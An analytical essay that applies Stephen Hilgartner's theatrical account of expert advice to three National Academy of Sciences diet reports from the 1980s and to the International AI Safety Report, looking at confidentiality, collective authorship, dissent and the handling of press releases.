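# Stephen Hilgartner's Science on Stage and its application to AI expert reports

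## What does Science on Stage say about how expert advice wins belief?

Stephen Hilgartner's *Science on Stage* (2000) is a sociological study of how committees of scientists get governments and the public to believe their advice. It examines one adviser, the US National Academy of Sciences, through three of its reports on diet and health. Hilgartner treats expert advice as a kind of theatre. An advisory body shows its audience some of its work and hides the rest, and part of its authority depends on how well it does both. Other researchers have since used the idea. *COVID-19 and science advice on the ‘Grand Stage’*, for example, applies it to SAGE, the committee that advised the British government during the pandemic. The idea also suits the expert bodies that now advise governments on artificial intelligence, such as the United Nations scientific panel on AI and the group that writes the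 International AI Safety Report.

Hardly anyone who reads an expert report can check it, and this is the problem behind the book. Lippard (2010), in *Science as performance*, a blog essay on Hilgartner, points out that most lay people cannot even discuss the details of the evidence with the experts, so they fall back on other signs of credibility. Socrates raises the same difficulty in Plato's *Charmides*, where he holds that only a real doctor can tell a real doctor from a sufficiently persuasive quack. Lippard takes from the law professor Scott Brewer a list of what non-experts can try: second-guessing the substance, applying general standards of evidence, watching the expert's demeanour and looking at credentials. These can expose a crude fraud but may all fail when two genuine experts disagree, and a court often has to rule long before the disagreement is settled.

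Hilgartner (2000), in *Enter advisers, stage left, with facts*, a short article about the book, wrote that public trust in experts had declined since the 1960s and that the BSE ("mad cow disease") affair had eroded it further. Someone who asks whether genetically modified food is safe soon has to ask whose word to take, which methods to trust and how much evidence would justify a change, so the question becomes largely about the people giving the advice.

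### The Academy and its committees

President Lincoln signed the Academy's charter in 1863. The Academy is a private body that honours leading scientists with membership and advises the nation. It now works alongside sister academies for engineering and medicine under the joint name National Academies. It has no laboratories, and its advice comes from temporary committees. According to the Academies' brochure and committee handbook, both collected in EPA's *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016), these committees draw on more than 6,000 unpaid experts and produce 200 to 300 reports a year.

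A study committee has roughly 10 to 20 members and usually sits for six months to two years. It follows a written statement of task, generally for a federal agency that pays for the study. Members hear testimony in public, deliberate in private and send their draft to outside reviewers before the sponsor sees it. The handbook dates from 2005, after the reports Hilgartner studied. It is therefore good evidence of how the Academies organise such work, but weaker evidence of what happened in his cases.

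### From persons to organisations

Hilgartner took his theatrical metaphor from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who studied how people behave in one another's company. Goffman's *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1956) starts from a problem much like the one readers of expert reports face. People who meet a stranger want to know things they cannot observe, such as whether the stranger is competent or trustworthy. They have to rely on signs and take the stranger partly on faith until later events show whether they were right. The stranger therefore has good reason to control those signs, and Goffman calls this control impression management.

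People perform on the front stage and prepare backstage, where they routinely do things that would contradict the performance. For example, a watch repairer's customer leaves a broken watch and collects a working one, but doesn't see how long the job took or how many mistakes the repairer made, which she would need to know to judge the bill. Many performances need a team, and arguing in front of the audience spoils the effect. Members therefore don't take a public position until the team has agreed on one, and then they stick to it.

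Hilgartner analysed an organisation as a performer, where Goffman had mostly analysed people. *The improvised expert*, a study of a nuclear safety workshop in Fukushima, credits this step with reviving interest in Goffman among scholars of science. An academy can control its reports, press briefings, membership lists and who is let in, much as a person controls their face and tone of voice. Its front stage is what it shows its audiences (the report, the launch, the names of contributors), and its backstage is the work it keeps from them, including deliberations, early drafts and reviewers' comments. Hilgartner uses the term "stage management" for the means of controlling what is shown and what is hidden.

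### How the Academy manages its stage

Academy reports typically present a single story of scientific agreement, in one voice that stands for many authors. Under the procedures in the EPA collection, individual members often draft separate chapters. Staff help combine the chapters and make the style consistent. The whole committee becomes the "author of record", and individuals generally get no credit for particular passages. Most committees reach unanimous agreement, but they don't have to. The Academies warn members against weakening their analysis for the sake of consensus, and any member has the right to issue a dissenting opinion.

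Experts who disagree may have several reasons to write as one. Beatty (2006), in *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, looked at a group of scientists who had to decide the maximum acceptable dose of radiation. Worries about credibility and authority affected how they weighed consensus against reporting their differences accurately. A passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement* gives two possible motives, a paternalistic belief that the public is better off hearing one voice and the experts' wish to protect their standing. A joint text is also attractive because people trust a description more when several witnesses reach it independently, and ten names on one text can look like ten separate judgments, even if the ten spent a year negotiating the wording.

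The committee's deliberations are confidential because its collective voice would be hard to keep up if outsiders could watch the members put it together. After a closed meeting, the Academies post a brief summary that lists the members present, the topics and the materials, but includes nothing of substance. The committee receives reviewers' comments without names. Under the National Academies' *Guidelines for the Review of Products*, reviewers should not reveal their comments, or any changes to the draft, even after publication. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work* applies the same lasting secrecy to all drafts and review documents. The Academies do publish the reviewers' names. According to *The improvised expert*, *Science on Stage* includes a "vouching network" among the elements of the Academy's performance. The list of reviewers looks like part of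 one, because the names lend weight to the report even though readers can't see what the reviewers thought of the draft.

Hilgartner interprets confidentiality as a way to withhold details that might damage the appearance of unity or let outsiders build an alternative account of the deliberations. A journalist who wants to report what happened inside a committee has little more than attendance lists to work from. The Academies say instead that closed meetings keep political and sponsor influence away from the draft, and that anonymity lets reviewers speak freely. Both explanations can be true, because the same rules that let reviewers criticize a draft bluntly also keep their criticism from the public.

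Hilgartner observes that the Academy finds it unavoidable, and even useful, to publish descriptions of what happens backstage. In this official account, disinterested characters follow impersonal procedures in an objective space. The brochure that EPA reprinted fits this pattern. It describes experts who serve without pay, as individuals rather than representatives of any organisation, after screening for conflicts of interest. Their work passes through four numbered stages with checks at every step. A heading in the current National Academies' *Process* reads "Rigorous Processes That Ensure Trust". According to the brochure, committee members do have opinions, but a point of view, which the Academies try to balance across the committee, is different from a conflict of interest, which normally rules a person out. The account may be accurate, but a reader cannot compare it with what happened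 in any particular committee, because the Academy both writes the account and keeps the records.

The last mechanism Hilgartner describes limits what committee members may say, depending on where they are, when they speak and who is present. The rules in the EPA collection give examples. Members can argue freely in closed session. At an open meeting, the chair should explain its purpose so that nobody mistakes a passing remark for the committee's position. Before publication, members may discuss the study's scope, sponsor, cost and committee membership, but they must decline interviews about the findings and requests for early briefings. If a reporter asks leading questions, members are often advised to speak to the Academies' news office before answering. The official concern is that an early briefing could commit a committee to a position the evidence does not fully support, or expose it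 to the charge that the sponsor approved the conclusions. The rules also mean that the public hears the committee's agreed account before any member's own.

### What critics do about it

Stage management can fail. Of the three diet reports, one became very influential, one lost most of its credibility, and the Academy cancelled the third before publication. Critics can "upstage" the Academy, in Hilgartner's word, in several ways. They can emphasize uncertainty and gaps in the data that a confident summary leaves out. They can bring forward a qualified scientist who rejects the conclusion, which undermines the impression that experts agree even if few others share that scientist's view. They can also accuse the committee of bias, which challenges the official account's portrayal of its members as disinterested.

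Outsiders can do all of that without help, but a leak requires an insider to disclose backstage information without authorisation. Critics can then use the leaked information to support their other allegations. Confidentiality probably makes leaks more powerful, because the public has so little other information to compare them with.

### An invented example: seven votes to three

Suppose a committee of ten, working under Academy rules, has to decide whether the evidence justifies a lower safety limit for a food preservative. In closed session, seven members think it does and three think the studies are too weak. After months of redrafting, all ten accept a text in which the evidence "supports" a lower limit and better studies are "a priority". Nobody files a dissent. The Academy publishes the text with all ten members' names, a list of reviewers and its usual description of the process.

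The rules require every author to approve the final draft, so a reader can infer that all ten were willing to put their names to these sentences. The reader cannot tell whether all ten are equally confident, or whether the three persuaded the majority to accept weaker wording, because a committee that agreed from the start could have published the same page.

A reader can learn little from the agreed text about whether a committee was split. In a made-up example, committees that agree from the start always publish a single text, and committees split seven to three do so nine times in ten. A reader who thought the two situations equally likely before seeing a single text should then lower the chance of a split only slightly, from 50% to 0.9 / (1 + 0.9), or about 47%.

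Published dissent may be rarer in reality than in these numbers. *Minority Reports* (Dang, 2023) describes a US National Institutes of Health programme that ran expert panels on disputed medical questions from 1977 to 2013 and explicitly allowed minority reports. The panels produced more than 160 consensus reports, and a minority report appeared only three times. Many of the panels presumably did agree, but when published dissent is that rare, its absence is weak evidence of agreement.

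Omissions from an agreed text can matter a good deal. Dang cites the fourth assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel's scientists could not agree on how much melting polar ice sheets would add to sea-level rise, so they left that contribution out, and the published projection fell well below later observations.

Now suppose that one of the three leaks the vote to a newspaper. If the leak is genuine, readers know that the committee split, and anyone who believed the report because all ten experts seemed convinced has reason to be less sure. Readers still don't know either side's reasons or when the vote took place. Academy committees can change their conclusions up to the final sign-off, so members who disagreed at the second meeting may have been honestly persuaded by the last. The leaker also chose what to pass on. Even so, critics can now claim that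 the committee buried a disagreement, and the Academy has to defend its conduct as well as its reading of the studies. Dang recommends that groups without a consensus publish a minority report beside the majority's. If the committee had done so, readers would have learned about the split and the reasons for it at the same time.

### Performance and truth

Goffman did not mean "performance" as an accusation. In his preface he cautioned that the stage presents make-believe, while life presumably presents things that are real and sometimes not well rehearsed. Some of his performers calculate every effect, while others follow the traditions of their role and give a well-designed impression without meaning to. A committee chair who keeps a draft secret because the Academy has always done so is managing impressions in this sense, and may be entirely honest.

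The analysis also does not decide whether the advice is right. Hilgartner set out to explain how advice gains and loses credibility, and he does not treat confidentiality as wrong in itself. A sound report can have the same collective voice and the same confidentiality as a mistaken one. Lippard adds that con artists use these techniques too, and that an audience judging only by staging could do no better than chance in choosing between two equally skilled performers. But a performance also contains arguments and evidence, he says, and an audience can test those for logic and against what it already knows. It can also look into the experts' track records and ask other experts what they think. Lay readers will do some of this badly, but these are the checks that bear on whether the preservative is safe, and a leaked vote adds at most a little to them.

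## What do the three diet reports show, and how far does that evidence reach?

Hilgartner's three diet reports date from 1980 to 1985. *Toward Healthful Diets* (1980) was discredited, and *Diet, Nutrition, and Cancer* (1982) was influential. The third report, which was cancelled, is described by Hilgartner as a proposed revision of the Academy's recommended allowances, the official table of how much of each nutrient people need. The adviser and the subject are roughly the same in all three cases, while the outcomes differ. Hilgartner also treats the reports' texts as one of the means of controlling what outsiders can see.

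A separate inquiry covered the first two reports. In the autumn of 1982, eleven members of Congress, several of them from farming states, complained that the Academy had contradicted itself and asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to find out why. GAO published its findings in *National Academy of Sciences' Reports on Diet and Health* (1984). Its staff had interviewed 20 scientists and doctors and compared the work on each report with the Academy's usual procedures. They didn't judge the science, and they hired no outside experts because they thought anyone qualified would already have an opinion. The Academy refused to show them the members' bias forms or the reviewers' comments, so on those points even GAO had to rely on the official account of the backstage.

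### *Toward Healthful Diets* (1980)

The Academy's Food and Nutrition Board, a standing committee, wrote this report on its own initiative. A Senate committee had published national dietary goals in 1977, and other groups were offering their own dietary advice. Some Board members thought much of this advice had no sound scientific basis. The Department of Agriculture withdrew a proposed contract for the work in 1978, so the Board paid for the study itself. The task force could afford to meet only at the Board's regular meetings, and the text went through ten revisions before the full Board of 15 approved it.

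The Board advised healthy adults to eat a varied diet, keep to a suitable weight and use salt in moderation. Its report spent a page and a half on cancer and found no basis for telling people to change the proportions of fat and other major nutrients in their diet to avoid the disease. The Board also declined to advise the public to eat less cholesterol to prevent heart disease. The Senate committee, the American Heart Association and the government's 1980 guidelines had all recommended eating less fat and cholesterol.

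The Board wrote the report for dietitians, teachers and other professionals, but the Academy publicised it with a press release and a press conference. According to GAO, the Board's chairman and the head of the task force did not review the release until immediately before the press conference. Some medical groups and officials then understood the message to be that people could eat as much fat and cholesterol as they liked, which the report's authors denied. These groups and officials also asked why the Board would recommend eating less salt when they considered the evidence for that weaker than the evidence against cholesterol.

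Consumer groups criticized the Board's members, several of whom had research grants from food companies or worked for them as consultants. The Academy had known this when it appointed them, and it defended them as excellent researchers. The Board's Consumer Liaison Panel resigned over the report, objecting to the industry ties, the publicity and the lack of epidemiologists (who study disease in whole populations) on the Board. GAO describes no leaked documents in this case, but the resignation had some of the effect of a leak, because outsiders learned from it that people close to the Board had objected.

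The Academy had received little warning of this from its review. It sent the draft to four scientists, two industry representatives and two consumer representatives. The task force chairman told GAO that only the consumer panel's comments were critical, and those comments are missing from the records of the Academy's central review committee. That committee's former vice-chairman said nothing in the document was scientifically controversial. Two congressional subcommittees held hearings on it within weeks of publication. In September 1980 the Academy changed its rules to require another check of a standing board's membership before the board took on a study outside its original task.

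### *Diet, Nutrition, and Cancer* (1982)

The National Cancer Institute paid for the second report, under a contract that called for dietary recommendations to the public. Two Food and Nutrition Board members told GAO that they had refused to do the study within the Board because they thought the evidence, rather than the contract, should decide whether to recommend anything. The Academy gave the work to a new committee of 13. Its chairman and the members GAO interviewed said they would have left out the guidelines, despite the contract, if the evidence had not justified them.

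The committee held a public meeting and two scientific conferences, and its members approved the text unanimously. They proposed "interim" guidelines that advised Americans to cut fat from about 40% of their calories to 30%, eat fruit, vegetables and whole grains daily, eat very little salt-cured or smoked food, and drink alcohol only in moderation.

The Academy took more care over the presentation this time. It printed the members' affiliations in an appendix. The night before the press conference, it held a dinner where officials and interest groups could question the authors. GAO's account of the Academy's usual press conferences could almost illustrate Hilgartner's book. Staff rehearsed the scientists with hostile questions. Interest group representatives could attend as observers, but only accredited journalists could ask questions, because the Academy didn't want anyone to use the event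 to make a statement.

Farming and meat groups attacked the report anyway. They called the committee one-sided because it had no food technologist, and they pointed out that the press release went beyond the report. The report discussed foods eaten mainly in other countries, such as smoked mutton and salted fish, but the release advised Americans to limit specific smoked, pickled and cured meats that the report never mentioned. The Academy's press staff had added these examples because they expected the public to ask which foods the advice meant. The project director replied that the examples came from an earlier Academy report on which the committee had relied. The Department of Agriculture complained that the executive summary was much less tentative than the main text. GAO compared the two and found that their conclusions were worded almost identically.

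Some of the criticism came from the Academy's own Food and Nutrition Board, which had commented on the draft in confidence. Two of its members told GAO that the comments were critical, and some members also criticised the report publicly after its release. This is the closest thing to a leak in GAO's account of the 1982 report.

Outside reviews did less damage to the report than its opponents may have hoped. Consultants hired by two meat-industry bodies judged the committee's review of the population studies thorough and its advice on fat prudent, although they found no support for eating less meat as such. Two members of Congress asked the Council for Agricultural Science and Technology for a critique, but its contributors could not agree, so the council published their separate essays. The Department of Health and Human Services wanted the recommendations put into practice.

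The advice on fat also lasted. *Diet and Health* (1989), by a later committee of the National Research Council, the Academy's operating arm, recommended that individuals get 30% or less of their calories from fat. The committee thought it would be "derelict" to ignore the evidence while waiting for absolute proof. Frank Press, the Academy's president, had defended the 1982 committee in similar terms. But because the 1989 report came from the same institution, it is hardly an independent test of who had been right.

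### The cancelled revision (1985)

The Food and Nutrition Board had published and periodically revised the Recommended Dietary Allowances since 1943, and a tenth edition was due in 1985. On 23 September the *New York Times* reported that the draft would lower some allowances. The same day, the Food Research and Action Center, an anti-hunger group, warned that the change could leave more Americans hungry. The draft was still confidential, so an insider had most likely leaked it.

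Two weeks later, on 7 October, the Academy announced that it would not issue the new edition, citing a scientific dispute. The authors and reviewers had failed to agree on some of the allowances. Under the Academy's procedure, authors had the benefit of the doubt on contested points, but if they and the reviewers still disagreed, the president decided. An official had recently told GAO that presidents rarely had to step in.

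The argument continued in public. The journal *Science* reported that the Academy had cancelled the report, and printed letters from Press and Henry Kamin, the committee's chairman. In 1987 Victor Herbert, James Olson and Robert Hodges, who had worked on the draft, published recommended intakes for iron, folate and several vitamins in a nutrition journal under their own names. Readers could now see individual scientists' reasoning on nutrients that the Academy had planned to cover in one agreed table. The Academy finally published a tenth edition in 1989.

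The dates don't show whether the leak caused the Academy to cancel the report. The publicity may have made the Academy less willing to publish. But the deadlock may have come first and led somebody to leak the draft, in which case the Academy might have cancelled the edition even if no newspaper had covered it.

### Why the 1980 and 1982 reports disagreed

GAO's explanation has little to do with staging. The two groups had different tasks and very different means, as GAO's figures show.

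| | *Toward Healthful Diets* | *Diet, Nutrition, and Cancer* |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Six-member task force of a standing board | 13-member committee chosen for the study |
| Cost | About $10,000 | About $1 million, including a second volume on research needs |
| Length | 24 pages | 460 pages |
| Works cited | 52 | 1,738 |
| Most persuasive evidence | Trials in which people change their diet | Agreement between laboratory and population studies |

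GAO considered the last row the most important and divided the scientists into two schools. It placed the 1982 committee in the "possibility of preventive benefit" school. These scientists reasoned that cancer kills so many people that even a small fall in the rate would help many. They would tell the public now if several kinds of evidence pointed the same way and the change carried no known risk. The 1980 authors wanted proof of benefit first, because they thought dietary advice, like a new drug, implies a promise that it is safe and works. They added that people would stop believing scientists if the promised benefits failed to appear.

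The two groups largely agreed that advice is justified when different lines of evidence converge, but they disagreed about whether the evidence had converged. New research may have contributed to the disagreement, since 19% of the works cited in the 1982 report dated from 1980 or later. The project director thought the new data were significant, but two former Board members did not.

The 1980 report did not fully document how its conclusions were reached. The 1982 committee said in a footnote that it disagreed with the 1980 report but gave no reasons. GAO thought that both omissions had fed the controversy, and suggested that the Academy explain such differences of judgment in future reports.

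The members of Congress had written that "in 1980 the Academy said one thing" and in 1982 another. The Academy's officials saw no contradiction, because each report was only the opinion of its authors, not an official Academy position. Hilgartner's idea of the collective voice helps explain the disagreement. The Academy formally vouched only for how the authors had done the work, but its name gave each report much of its weight, so people outside naturally heard the Academy speaking both times.

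### What three cases can and cannot show

The comparison is good evidence that stage management happens and that people fight over it. It also shows that the Academy's prestige and procedures are not enough to make a report credible. GAO found that the 1980 and 1982 reports had both followed the standard procedures, yet they fared very differently.

It is much harder to say why the 1982 report fared better than the 1980 one. It had better staging, but it also had a hundred times the budget, newer evidence, a committee chosen for the task and far fuller documentation. Any of these might explain its success, and so might its agreement with other authoritative groups. The committee's chairman told GAO that the fat guideline was stronger because it broadly agreed with those groups' advice. The 1980 report had gone against several of them. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need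 reports that had some of these features without the others, such as a cheap, badly presented report that agreed with other groups.

GAO's account offers something close to a controlled comparison, because the 1980 and 1982 press releases both named foods that were not in the reports. The mention of potatoes in 1980 never became an issue, but the mention of cured meat in 1982 drew loud protests from the industry. The Academy had made much the same mistake both times, so the difference probably came from who stood to lose by it. A gap between a report and its press release is useful only to a critic who has a reason to look for one. This supports Hilgartner's interest in such gaps, but it also suggests that industry interests decide which of them matter.

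The choice of cases limits the evidence further. The Academy was issuing about 350 reports a year at the time, and Hilgartner picked three that caused public disputes. That choice makes sense for studying how staging works, because disputes expose drafts and disagreements. But three disputed reports can't show how often staging affects a report's fate. Hundreds of undisputed reports went through broadly similar procedures, and most readers may have believed them simply because nobody objected.

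### Objections to the metaphor

The book won the Society for Social Studies of Science's Rachel Carson Prize in 2002. A reviewer in *New Genetics and Society* called it "a useful contribution" to debates about how to study experts in public policy. Its theatrical metaphor is still open to several objections.

One objection is that Hilgartner can describe a success, a failure and a cancellation equally well as performances, so the metaphor doesn't explain any of them. The book's partial reply is that researchers can use the metaphor to decide where to look for trouble. It predicts that critics will attack the places where an adviser controls what others see, and in 1980 and 1982 they did attack the committees' membership and the press releases. But they also attacked the evidence, and the metaphor doesn't predict which attack will succeed.

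Lippard also thinks that interaction with the audience strains the metaphor, because a theatre audience mostly sits and watches. Hilgartner answers that audience members can take the stage themselves, as the meat industry did when it commissioned its own review. Lippard points out that they also talk to one another, through a web of social relationships that the metaphor leaves out. Women's magazines, for example, turned the 1982 report's guidelines into "anti-cancer diets" of their own, and a company used the report in advertisements that led to a federal action for false advertising. By then, much of what the public heard about the report came from people the Academy did not control.

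Others may feel that the book debunks science, since "stagecraft" sounds like trickery even if the author doesn't mean it that way. Hilgartner replies that every advisory system controls information somehow, so the choice is between different ways of doing it. He criticises those who think only closed meetings can produce independent advice, but also those who romanticise openness. If outsiders can watch the meetings, for example, members may move their sensitive discussions elsewhere. This fairly answers the charge that he is accusing the Academy of wrongdoing, though readers may still trust it less after seeing how it rehearses its press conferences.

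The most serious objection is to Hilgartner's decision not to judge the science. A report may lose credibility because it is wrong, and an analysis that ignores this possibility could blame critics' tactics for damage that the evidence caused. Hilgartner can reply that people had to decide whom to believe before anyone knew who was right, and that the standard of proof was itself in dispute. GAO's interviews support the second point, since scientists told its staff that they could never all agree on a single standard. But the objection still stands, because if the 1980 report did give too little weight to the population studies, as some scientists charged, that could explain much of its loss of credibility. Finding out would require going back to those studies, which neither Hilgartner nor GAO did.

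## How does the International AI Safety Report use front stage and backstage?

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how people might manage those risks. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, thirty nations agreed to support it. The British government then asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. An interim edition came out in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026.

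No published study appears to apply Hilgartner's ideas to this report. Powell and McKelvey (2024) come close by treating AI policymaking in Britain and Canada as drama, but they cite the political scientist Maarten Hajer and the literary theorist Kenneth Burke rather than Hilgartner. This section applies his concepts to the report's published documents, which are good evidence of what the organisers put on the front stage but much weaker evidence of what happened in their meetings.

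### The published rules

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of principles and procedures, is the closest thing to an official account of the backstage. Under these procedures, the Chair can appoint the writers and a group of senior advisers. An Expert Advisory Panel, nominated by governments and international organisations, comments on drafts. A secretariat inside the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) collects the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits.

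One of the AI report's principles is that outsiders should be able to learn how it is produced, except where governments need to keep something confidential or classified. This exception protects governments, which also nominate the panel, whereas the Academy closes its meetings partly to keep sponsors away from the draft. Outsiders can't tell how often anyone has used the exception, since a confidential comment would leave no trace in the published text.

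Another principle calls for transparency about sources and about contributors' interests. The report does well on sources, marking with an asterisk every reference that an AI company published or that mostly company-affiliated authors wrote. It also lists contributors' names and employers. The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), notes that one senior adviser contributed before taking a job at Meta. But readers can't learn about shares, grants or consulting work from an employer's name, and the contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no declarations of interest. The secretariat may have collected declarations and kept them private.

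Bengio wrote in the interim edition that he had excluded input from private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan's nominee on the panel worked for Sony. He said companies could submit evidence for the next edition. By 2026 the acknowledgements listed 18 companies as reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. The report puts the companies' names on the front stage but keeps their comments backstage.

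The UK government's page for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), claims that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". The next two sentences praise the "valuable input" of industry leaders and explain that the writers included feedback "where needed". Feedback that changes a text has influenced it, so the claim can't be literally true. It probably means that no company or government could dictate the wording, which is a weaker but more believable claim.

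The rules also forbid policy recommendations, which makes it easier for governments with very different policies to support the same report. The reports have not always followed this rule. The interim edition concludes that the precautionary principle "implies an urgent need to broker consensus" and to spend resources on the risks. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes requiring live monitoring of potentially dangerous AI systems as "critical", which most ministers would take as advice. But these are isolated sentences in long documents, and the great bulk of the text describes options without choosing between them.

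The Chair has the final say on the report's scope, its writers and its exact wording. Disputes with the panel go through three steps:

1. The Chair and secretariat try to bring the panel members to a consensus.
2. If they still disagree after their meetings, the Chair decides.
3. The panel sees a near-final version, and any member who still objects can have a differing view noted in a footnote or appendix.

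Only panel members, including governments' nominees, can formally record an objection. Any member of an Academy committee can write a dissent, but the AI report's procedures give no similar right to its writers or senior advisers, who "assume shared credit". The people who know the evidence best therefore have no formal way to object.

These procedures formally covered only the first report, and the UK government promised to review them before any later one. Its page on the panel and procedures, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), added a new list of panel members in July 2025 but no new procedures. It is unclear from the page whether the three steps still applied to the 2026 edition.

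### Who stands behind the 2026 edition?

The 2026 edition contains two statements about whose judgment it expresses. According to its introductory pages, the independent writing team, under the Chair's leadership, "jointly had full discretion over its content" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The disclaimer gives the Chair "ultimate responsibility". These statements are compatible as long as the Chair and the writers agree. If they disagree, the Chair has the final say, provided the 2024 rules still hold.

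The disclaimer adds that the report "does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair", any individual contributor or any government that supported it. The 2024 and 2025 editions lacked the word "necessarily". Taken literally, the older wording meant that the report didn't represent the views of anyone who had worked on it, so the change is an improvement. But although the aide has found a person responsible for the text, the aide still hasn't found anyone who is committed to agreeing with it.

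According to the list of contributors in the International AI Safety Report, its panel "provided technical feedback only" and endorses no particular policy. That sounds like a reviewer's role, but the suggested citation at the back includes the panel's 32 members among the report's 93 authors.

The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) describes the report as "authored by a diverse group of over 100 independent experts" and "backed by" the panel. According to the report itself, a team of just over 30 wrote it and the hundred experts gave guidance. The number of authors is therefore about 30, 93 or more than 100, depending on which page the aide reads.

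"Backed" could mean that the panel's members agree with the findings, support the project, or only commented on a draft. The release describes them as nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations". Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a summary on Bengio's website, gives the number as 29 nations plus the EU, the UN and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Press coverage presented the panel's backing as that of the countries themselves, including China, although the disclaimer says that the report doesn't necessarily represent any government's views.

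Governments also help to spread the report. The July 2025 panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice commits members to "share and promote the findings" at home. The Australian government's copy of the *Second key update* (2025), one of two short updates issued between the full editions, opens by naming Australia's panel member and four Australian organisations that contributed. This looks like Hilgartner's "vouching network" adapted for a local audience. Australian readers see names they may already trust, but not what those people thought of the draft.

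The press release gives the report more authors and firmer support than the report itself does. This doesn't prove an intention to mislead, since press officers condense and large scientific projects are often generous with authorship. The Academy's 1982 press release also went beyond its report, and the meat industry noticed at once because the added words threatened its sales. The vague phrase "backed by" may have attracted so little attention because it cost nobody any money.

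### Disagreement in print

An Academy report usually presents its experts as agreeing, whereas the AI report's contributors admit that they disagree. In the 2025 edition they wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and the interim edition had an almost identical sentence. But the 96 experts make even this admission in a collective voice, without saying who disagrees with whom or about what. When the interim edition describes a dispute over the pace of AI progress, it attributes one view to "some experts" and the other to "other experts".

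Disclosing disagreement is more honest than leaving it out. Readers of the invented preservative committee's report had to guess whether its members had disagreed, because the text showed no sign of it. Readers of the AI report know that its contributors disagreed, though they don't know how many were on each side.

The interim edition's section of differing views contains two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the 32-member panel. He first objected that the report's tone was "excessively negative". He acknowledged that the text describes the future of AI as undecided, but worried that policymakers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever they did, and that the report would then influence them less. He was objecting to the impression the report would make rather than to any error in its evidence, so he was criticising the performance in almost exactly Hilgartner's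 sense.

In his second entry, on the report's content, he wanted later editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, and to cover regulatory as well as technical remedies. He called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

The later editions give some clues about what became of these requests. The 2025 edition adds a reassurance that "most of the time, in most applications", AI helps people and organisations to be more effective. That may be a response to his complaint about tone, but the text doesn't attribute it to anyone. On scope, the 2026 edition did roughly the opposite of what he had asked. It concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves broader concerns, including human rights, largely to other assessments. A footnote acknowledges that the 2025 edition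 had also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio's foreword attributes the narrower scope to "extensive consultation", but readers can't see who asked for it or who objected.

The contents pages of both full editions list no section of differing views and no reviewers' comments. A panel member may still have put an objection in a footnote, which the procedures also allow. The lack of a section doesn't prove agreement either, because the 2025 contributors said in the same volume that they still disagreed. The dissatisfied people may have been writers, who had no right to a printed objection. Panel members may also have preferred a small change of wording to having their country's name attached to a complaint.

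The introductory page of the 2026 edition no longer has the sentence about continuing disagreement. The report instead describes strong convergence on its core findings, while noting that some questions remain divisive. The evidence grew between the editions, so the experts may well agree more than they did. But the 2026 edition also covered fewer subjects and had one fewer government on its panel, and either change could make the group look more united.

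### The American refusal

That government was the United States. The 2025 edition names a Commerce Department official, Saif Khan, on the panel, and the July 2025 list names another, Abby Warren. The 2026 edition lists no American nominee. Bengio said in February 2026 that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department did not answer a journalist's request for an explanation.

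The United States may have refused to sign because American officials disliked something in the draft and failed to get it changed. The refusal may instead reflect general policy. A few weeks after the 2025 edition appeared, Vice President J.D. Vance gave a speech in Paris that, according to Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, signalled a shift from AI safety to AI opportunity. In January 2026 the United States also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. A government that is leaving international bodies might refuse to sign almost any joint report, so the refusal alone is weak evidence that it objected to this one.

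The panel lists complicate the policy explanation a little. In July, five months after Vance's speech, the United States still had a nominee, and a different one than in January, so the new direction had not by itself ended American participation. It ended between July and February, possibly because officials disliked a draft or because policy hardened further.

The American comments on the drafts would probably settle the question, but they are backstage. Many objections to particular findings would suggest that content mattered, while a few technical corrections would suggest that policy did. If the 2024 procedures still applied, the United States could also have stayed on the panel and published a differing view explaining its reasons. It gave no public explanation for declining to sign the report, and the only account of what happened comes from the report's Chair.

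The refusal also helps with the aide's problem. The United States' nominee had given technical feedback, so the country would be on the list if that were all a listing meant. Its absence suggests that governments regard being listed as some kind of endorsement, despite the statements about feedback on the inside pages.

### A chair who is also an advocate

Bengio has warned publicly for years that AI could threaten humanity's existence. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, and the 2026 edition lists it among his affiliations. In July 2026, as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, he said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

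That statement is close to a finding in the interim edition, which concluded that no existing technique gives "quantitative guarantees" about the safety of advanced systems. But the interim edition also reported no consensus among experts on how likely the worst outcomes are, which the quoted remark leaves out. The remark and the report can both be accurate, but audiences may stop distinguishing them, and either take the report as proof that science endorses Bengio's warnings or dismiss it because they have already dismissed him.

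The main argument against combining the roles is that the Chair has so much control. He decides the scope, picks the writers and settles the wording, all out of sight. Bias at these points needn't be deliberate. A chair who believes that losing control of AI is an urgent danger may find the researchers who study it more impressive. The interim edition cites *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a 2023 paper that called for urgent action on AI governance. Bengio, several of the report's senior advisers and its scientific lead helped write that paper. Experts normally cite their own work, and leaving the paper out would have been strange, but the overlap shows how close the advocates and the assessors are.

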